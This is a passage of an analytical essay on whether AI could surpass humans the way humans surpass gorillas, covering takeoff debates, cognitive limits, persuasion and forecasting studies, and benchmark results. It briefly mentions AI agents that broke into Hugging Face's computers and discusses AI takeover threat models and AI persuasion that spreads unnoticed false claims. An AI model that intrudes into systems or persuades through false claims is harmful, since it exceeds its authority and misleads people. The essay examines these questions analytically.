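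Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If 100 million people can each pool 1 per cent of their thinking, together they have the equivalent of a million people's thinking. A thousand AI systems that share everything have only a thousand systems' worth, so their better communication does not make up for their smaller number. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely past the threshold of sharing knowledge, and that printing brought large gains long after speech and writing. His reply is stronger if developers can run very many copies, because a hundred million systems that are as able as people and share everything would have 100 times the pooled thinking of the people in the example.

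Copying also changes Henrich's calculation. A developer can duplicate a trained network without losing any of its skills, so α is zero and a small population doesn't cause skills to disappear. But AI systems would still have to make new discoveries, many of which require experiments that take time.

### One clever mind or a large economy

Hanson, who defended the hard-steps model, debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008 (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that builds tools for improving its own tools, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge powerful enough to dominate most industries. He asks why this should be more believable when the tools are AI systems.

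Hanson's closest real example is Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson attributes this to useful tools needing thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also points out that farming and industry gave their inventors less of a lead than some earlier innovations did, mainly because other people could copy them.

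Hanson compares the arrival of AI with earlier jumps in growth, like those that came with farming and industry, and has suggested that the world economy might then double every week to month. He expects many companies to share in that growth, rather than one machine leaving everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky argues that no number of chimpanzees could do one person's intellectual work. He generally expects faster or larger minds to be worth more than additional minds, and better-designed minds to be worth more still. He mentions the 1999 chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. But voting is a poor way to combine ideas, and Kasparov had learned from generations of recorded games.

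The chimpanzee example shows that adding more individuals cannot make up for the lack of some abilities, but it does not show that one mind can do without a community. However clever Burke and Wills had been, they would have died without enough time to work out how to prepare nardoo. AI development since the debate partly fits Hanson's view, because several companies have stayed fairly close together and learned from one another's work. It also partly fits Yudkowsky's, because developers improved results mainly by building larger and better-trained models rather than by running more copies of weak ones.

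### Selection for something else

Even if human brains did improve suddenly, AI might not. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because evolution hardly selected for it in them, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at it. Similarly, a runner who has never swum can improve enormously in a month of swimming lessons, while an experienced swimmer can't. When selection began to favour the abilities behind technology and culture, our ancestors progressed quickly because many easy improvements were available.

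AI developers try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so Christiano expects fewer easy improvements to remain. An AI at the stage corresponding to a chimpanzee would already do a fair share of the work that a human-level AI could do. AI would then become steadily more important, with no sudden jump from useless to dominant.

Christiano gives two reasons why selection would have neglected the ability to develop technology, even though selection favours fitness and technology has greatly increased the number of humans. Selection cannot favour a trait because it will help distant descendants, and much of the benefit of passing on knowledge goes to the group, not to the person who passes it on.

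*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes this argument at length and explores its uncertainties. A reader who commented on the post agreed that simple changes must have improved chimpanzee-like brains, but said the question is whether AI developers would overlook changes like these. Developers do sometimes overlook simple improvements. In 2022, researchers at Google found that giving a large language model a few examples with the reasoning written out raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 per cent, without any retraining. But that improvement, on one kind of test, is far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and developers adopted the method quickly.

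Language models have mostly developed as Christiano would expect, since people found uses for them well before the models could carry out long projects. But his argument is about how suddenly AI improves, not how much, and a series of small steps could eventually leave machines as far ahead of us as one large jump would.

### What gave humans power over gorillas?

The argument about apes is often that AI will be to us as we are to gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom said that intelligence explains our power over other animals, so machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful too.

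Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that this gives listeners a picture of helplessness without explaining what would cause it. He wants anyone who uses the comparison to say which of our advantages over gorillas a machine would have over us, and how they know. Otherwise "better at some tasks" turns into "generally smarter", and then into "able to pursue a future of its own", with no argument in between. He notes that serious definitions of intelligence differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, while Bostrom is concerned with how well a system finds means to its ends. Success on familiar tasks may not show that a system has either ability.

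Brock is right that the comparison leaves out these steps, and they differ depending on what explains the gap between apes and humans. If our power came from better individual brains, the important question is whether a machine can solve unfamiliar problems that defeat people. If it came from shared knowledge and cooperation, the question is whether many AI systems can pool discoveries and act together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some ability to do this, but breaking into a company's computers is far from controlling the people who run it.

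People would also be in a better position than gorillas were. They would design the AI systems and could test them, improve them and cut off their power, while gorillas had no such control over the first humans. People share knowledge and cooperate in very large groups, and they can use AI systems of their own. These advantages matter less if people come to rely on machines they cannot check, or if the machines cooperate with one another.

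Brock's questions do not refute Bostrom's claim, which was only that such machines *could* be powerful. Brock accepts that software connected to important systems can be destructive. People have endangered gorillas mainly by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease, rarely with the aim of wiping them out. Mountain gorillas have increased to a little over 1,000 because people decided to protect them.

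## Is human cognition a limit for other minds?

Machines could surpass us as far as we surpass gorillas only if minds can be much more capable than ours. Machines escape most of the limits on human brains, but even a mind with better hardware might not be much more capable than a human one. Several writers think human abilities are already at or near a limit, though they do not all mean the same limit.

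### Can people understand everything that can be understood?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He starts from the result in computing theory that a universal computer can carry out any calculation another computer can, given enough time and memory. A laptop therefore differs from a supercomputer only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks human brains are universal in a similar way. A machine might think faster and remember more, but we could add speed and memory with tools, and he sees no other barrier to our understanding an explanation. He considers the belief that some truths are beyond human understanding little different from a belief in the supernatural.

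A difference in "only speed and memory" can still be very large. In principle, a person could work through Meta's Llama 3.1 model by hand. Producing one token takes roughly 810 billion multiplications and additions, so at one per second, without sleep, this would take about 26,000 years. The person would then have part of a word and might have no idea why the model produced it. Deutsch can reply that he is talking about explanations, not long calculations. But a mind exactly like ours that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds, so it would also find explanations sooner.

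In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp properties that rats cannot, and McGinn suspects that humans cannot grasp whatever connects the brain with consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which we may be able to solve, from mysteries, which we cannot. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, however long it practises. Chomsky sees no reason why natural selection should have given us minds that can form every true theory.

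Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, objected that animals are not baffled by what they cannot understand, because they cannot ask about it. People can at least ask how a brain produces consciousness. This is a reason for some optimism, but being able to ask a question doesn't mean we can answer it, and there could be other questions that we are unable to think of and so would never notice.

Both sides could cite a case from chess. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves, and strong players see no plan in most of them. Someone who agrees with McGinn may say there is a pattern that human minds miss. Deutsch could say there is no pattern, only a long list of facts, and so nothing to explain.

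The two views differ on whether there are truths people can't understand, but neither implies that machines can't surpass us. If McGinn and Chomsky are right, a mind built differently might grasp things that we cannot. It would probably have blind spots too, and if it learned from human writing, it might inherit ours. If Deutsch is right, no machine will know a truth that we could not in principle understand, but machines could still discover most truths before we do.

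### Surroundings and diminishing returns

A cleverer mind might not be able to do much more than we can, whatever it could understand. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence Brock contrasts with Bostrom's, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a mind's surroundings limit it as much as its brain does. Like Henrich, he thinks most of what makes a modern person capable is in books, tools and other people. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored about 126 on an IQ test, while many people with far higher scores achieve nothing remarkable. On this view, a brilliant machine would soon reach the limit of what its surroundings allowed and have to wait for the rest of civilisation to advance.

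Chollet is right that intelligence alone does not produce results, but a machine's surroundings need not resemble a person's. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. No human has ever had that much contact with other people, although today's models learn from their conversations far less efficiently than a person would.

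In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad also warns against assuming that steep growth will continue, citing a well-known 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026.

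He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in results such as chess ratings. This argument depends on the scale, because each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and it took chess programs past every human player.

Diminishing returns do not have to end in a limit. Suppose one round of self-improvement makes a system 10 per cent better, and each later round brings half the gain of the one before. The system will never become more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. But if the second round brings a half of the first round's gain, the third round a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the system is about twice as good after 1,000 rounds and four times as good after a million. It can keep improving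 without limit, though ever more slowly. Neither result depends on human ability. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but they would apply equally to a system that was already far ahead of us.

### People and their tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some limits lie close to trained human performance, though they do not claim that progress will stop. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* begins with the point that people have always extended their abilities with tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI, and they think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A later guide on their website, also called AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, so no system could remove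 them by improving its own design. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

Comparing AI with people who use AI makes sense only while the people add something. In the 1990s a strong chess player with a program could usually beat the program alone, but today's best programs gain little or nothing from human advice. AI Futures Project makes fun of this comparison by citing a 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and others pretend to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. The parallel is that a person standing on a train is, in some sense, larger than either one alone.

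Narayanan and Kapoor make a more testable claim. They say that many real tasks depend so much on chance that some error is unavoidable, and that trained people already come close to the minimum possible error. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

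AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to think the best humans have reached the minimum. Someone writing in 1980 would have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting, and someone writing in 2010 would have chosen the best individual forecasters, whom teams of such forecasters later beat. This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because performers also keep breaking records, by smaller and smaller margins, as they approach a real limit. The group's better argument is that our ancestors on the savannah gained nothing from distinguishing a probability of 60 per cent from one of 70, so it would be surprising if selection had perfected that skill.

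### Out-arguing debating champions

Researchers from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested persuasion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in each group's ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

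| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI in that experiment still beat them by 4.1 points.

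The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

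Deutsch could cite this result in support of his view, since the machines argued no better than the best people when given no more time or space than they had. But nobody who uses such a system to win votes or customers will slow it down, so its speed is an advantage whether or not it counts as a difference in understanding.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

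The critical response *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For persuasion, this is premature. Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interest, and a person who gives a few pence to a children's charity may be glad they did. The results do count against the broader idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, because the AI shifted opinion about 1.5 times as far as the debaters did, with participants drawn from the same pool.

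When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on donations when participants were given a new chance to donate. All the persuaders were strangers who communicated only by text, so a trusted friend, or an experienced salesperson in the same room, might do better than any of them.

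### Predicting elections and other events

Forecasting is closer to a fair test, because predictions can be checked against what happens. In February, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, said its team of professional forecasters was still ahead of AI but projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and machine forecasting, found AI systems roughly level with superforecasters, the small group of people whose predictions have consistently been the most accurate. On 5 September, an AI won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI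 to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places.

Luck can strongly affect the result of a single tournament. Suppose 30 of 300 equally skilled entrants were AI systems. An AI would win one tournament in ten by chance, but at least three AIs would reach the top five only about 0.8 per cent of the time, so the whole result is much better evidence than the win alone. These numbers are invented, though, and systems built on the same language models will tend to do well or badly together, which makes it more likely that several would finish near the top by luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition matches. He nevertheless changed his mind over the past year and now thinks AI is close to human performance.

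Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has not failed yet. It was about teams of trained people with simple tools, whereas the cup ranks separate entrants and its questions go well beyond geopolitics. AI would also have to do meaningfully better than people, not just match them, to prove the forecast wrong. But if AI results keep improving at this rate, it will soon be clear whether the forecast was right.

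Whether AI then goes far beyond people depends on how much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event occurs in 70 per cent of cases like this one. A forecaster who says 70 per cent has an average error of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

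and one who says 80 per cent does only slightly worse, at 0.22. If 70 per cent is the best anyone can do, human experts are already near the limit.

But the best possible forecast depends on what the forecaster knows, and some of what looks like chance may be missing information. If further research could divide these cases into two equal groups, with the event occurring 90 per cent of the time in one and 50 per cent in the other, the average errors would be 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17 overall.

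AI has an advantage in gathering information. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. One system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels. But there may be limits to how much forecasts can improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for film takings. These small margins might mean that little else is predictable, though leagues deliberately match teams closely to keep games uncertain, and the 3 per cent gain was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. The post gives AI about a 70 per cent chance of going far beyond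 top humans.

AI also still needs to improve on questions about what would happen if somebody acted differently, which are often the useful ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists still thought the systems were behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but were waiting for a better test.

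### Does learning from people cap a model at their level?

Most of these systems began by learning to predict human writing. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that this training need not limit them to human ability, because predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. For example, whoever wrote the sentence "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" could have started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest. Similarly, a chemist has to do an experiment before writing the results section of a paper, but a model predicting that section has to work out the results without doing the experiment.

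The argument shows that the training objective has no limit at the human level, but not that gradient descent gets past that level. A model that cannot find the factors can spread its guesses over many numbers and incur the loss. Also, if people usually get a question wrong, an accurate predictor of human text will usually reproduce the mistake, even if it can work out the right answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that an imitator can beat the people it imitates. They trained a network only on chess games between fairly weak players, rated up to 1,000, and it played at a level of about 1,500 when it chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability instead of picking moves at random in proportion to their probability. Suppose players in a certain position find the right move 40 per cent of the time and make each of two mistakes 30 per cent of the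 time. A network that copies those frequencies is also right 40 per cent of the time, while one that always plays the most common move is always right in that position.

This works like a vote. If 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the number who are right averages 60.6 with a standard deviation of

√(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

A majority needs 51, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

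Voting does not help with errors that the judges share. Suppose a common misconception makes all of them wrong on one question in five, and each is right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority will be right on nearly all of the other questions, but it can never do better than 80 per cent overall, however many judges vote. Similarly, in the chess experiment, a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in the games.

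A model that learns from many people can be better than any one of them, especially since no person has read as widely. It would still be limited by mistakes that nearly all of those people make and by facts that nobody has recorded. These limits come from learning from human data, and developers can avoid them by letting a system learn from something other than people.

### Learning from checked answers

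In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer without being able to find it. Developers give a model many problems and let it attempt each one many times. A program marks each attempt, and reinforcement learning strengthens the lines of reasoning that succeeded. No person has to supply a solution, so a method that nobody has used before can earn the same reward as a familiar one.

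The model needs to succeed sometimes. If it has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

and training has something to strengthen. If its chance is one in a billion, it will almost certainly learn nothing from that problem, and developers have to start it on easier ones.

In an early demonstration in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned from text and trained it by reinforcement learning on checked answers, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent, so voting can be combined with this kind of training.

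Reinforcement learning may not teach models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models from before and after reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems with hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly made the models better at choosing among methods they already had. The models were fairly small and their training was short, so the finding may not hold for larger ones. Even if it does, a method that a model finds once in 500 attempts is not necessarily one that a person would have found.

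Some knowledge is much slower to check. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to gather experience on real roads without killing people. They expect similar delays wherever learning requires experiments on people or institutions. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much experience those systems needed, and better learners would need less. That is a good objection for driving, but it is weaker for questions such as whether a drug causes cancer after 20 years, because any learner has to wait for the result.

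Election results take time to arrive, but companies can test a model's forecasting on a past election by giving it only the information available beforehand and comparing its forecast with the result. As Hindustan Times explains, they can then change the model's instructions, wipe its memory and ask again. They can't repeat the test this way with a human forecaster, who would remember who won.

### How machines compare with experts elsewhere

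Mathematics suits this kind of training, and AI systems have improved at it very quickly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath test is made up of research-level problems collected from mathematicians. When Epoch launched the hardest section, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and had then solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. The problems come from so many specialities that few mathematicians could solve more than a small share. But every problem had a known answer, so even a perfect score does not show that AI can go beyond what mathematicians collectively know. Solving open problems does show this, and Telling the Future mentions that models can now solve some important ones.

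People still lead on a test that Chollet helped to create. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules and aim of a series of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used the same software around every company's model. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

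The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between models. Which figure to use when comparing a machine with a person is less clear. If people count as more intelligent because of their tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then a machine should be allowed its tools too, and the human lead on this test nearly disappears. But the higher score does not measure how well the model would do on a new kind of task that nobody had prepared suitable software for.

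Long tasks are harder for AI because small risks of error add up. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete 100 steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls to half. In May 2026 it put this at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Failing half of two-day assignments would be unacceptable in an employee, though a model can try again for much less money.

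Companies' own work shows the same weakness. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's research agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the programming and ran the experiments themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.
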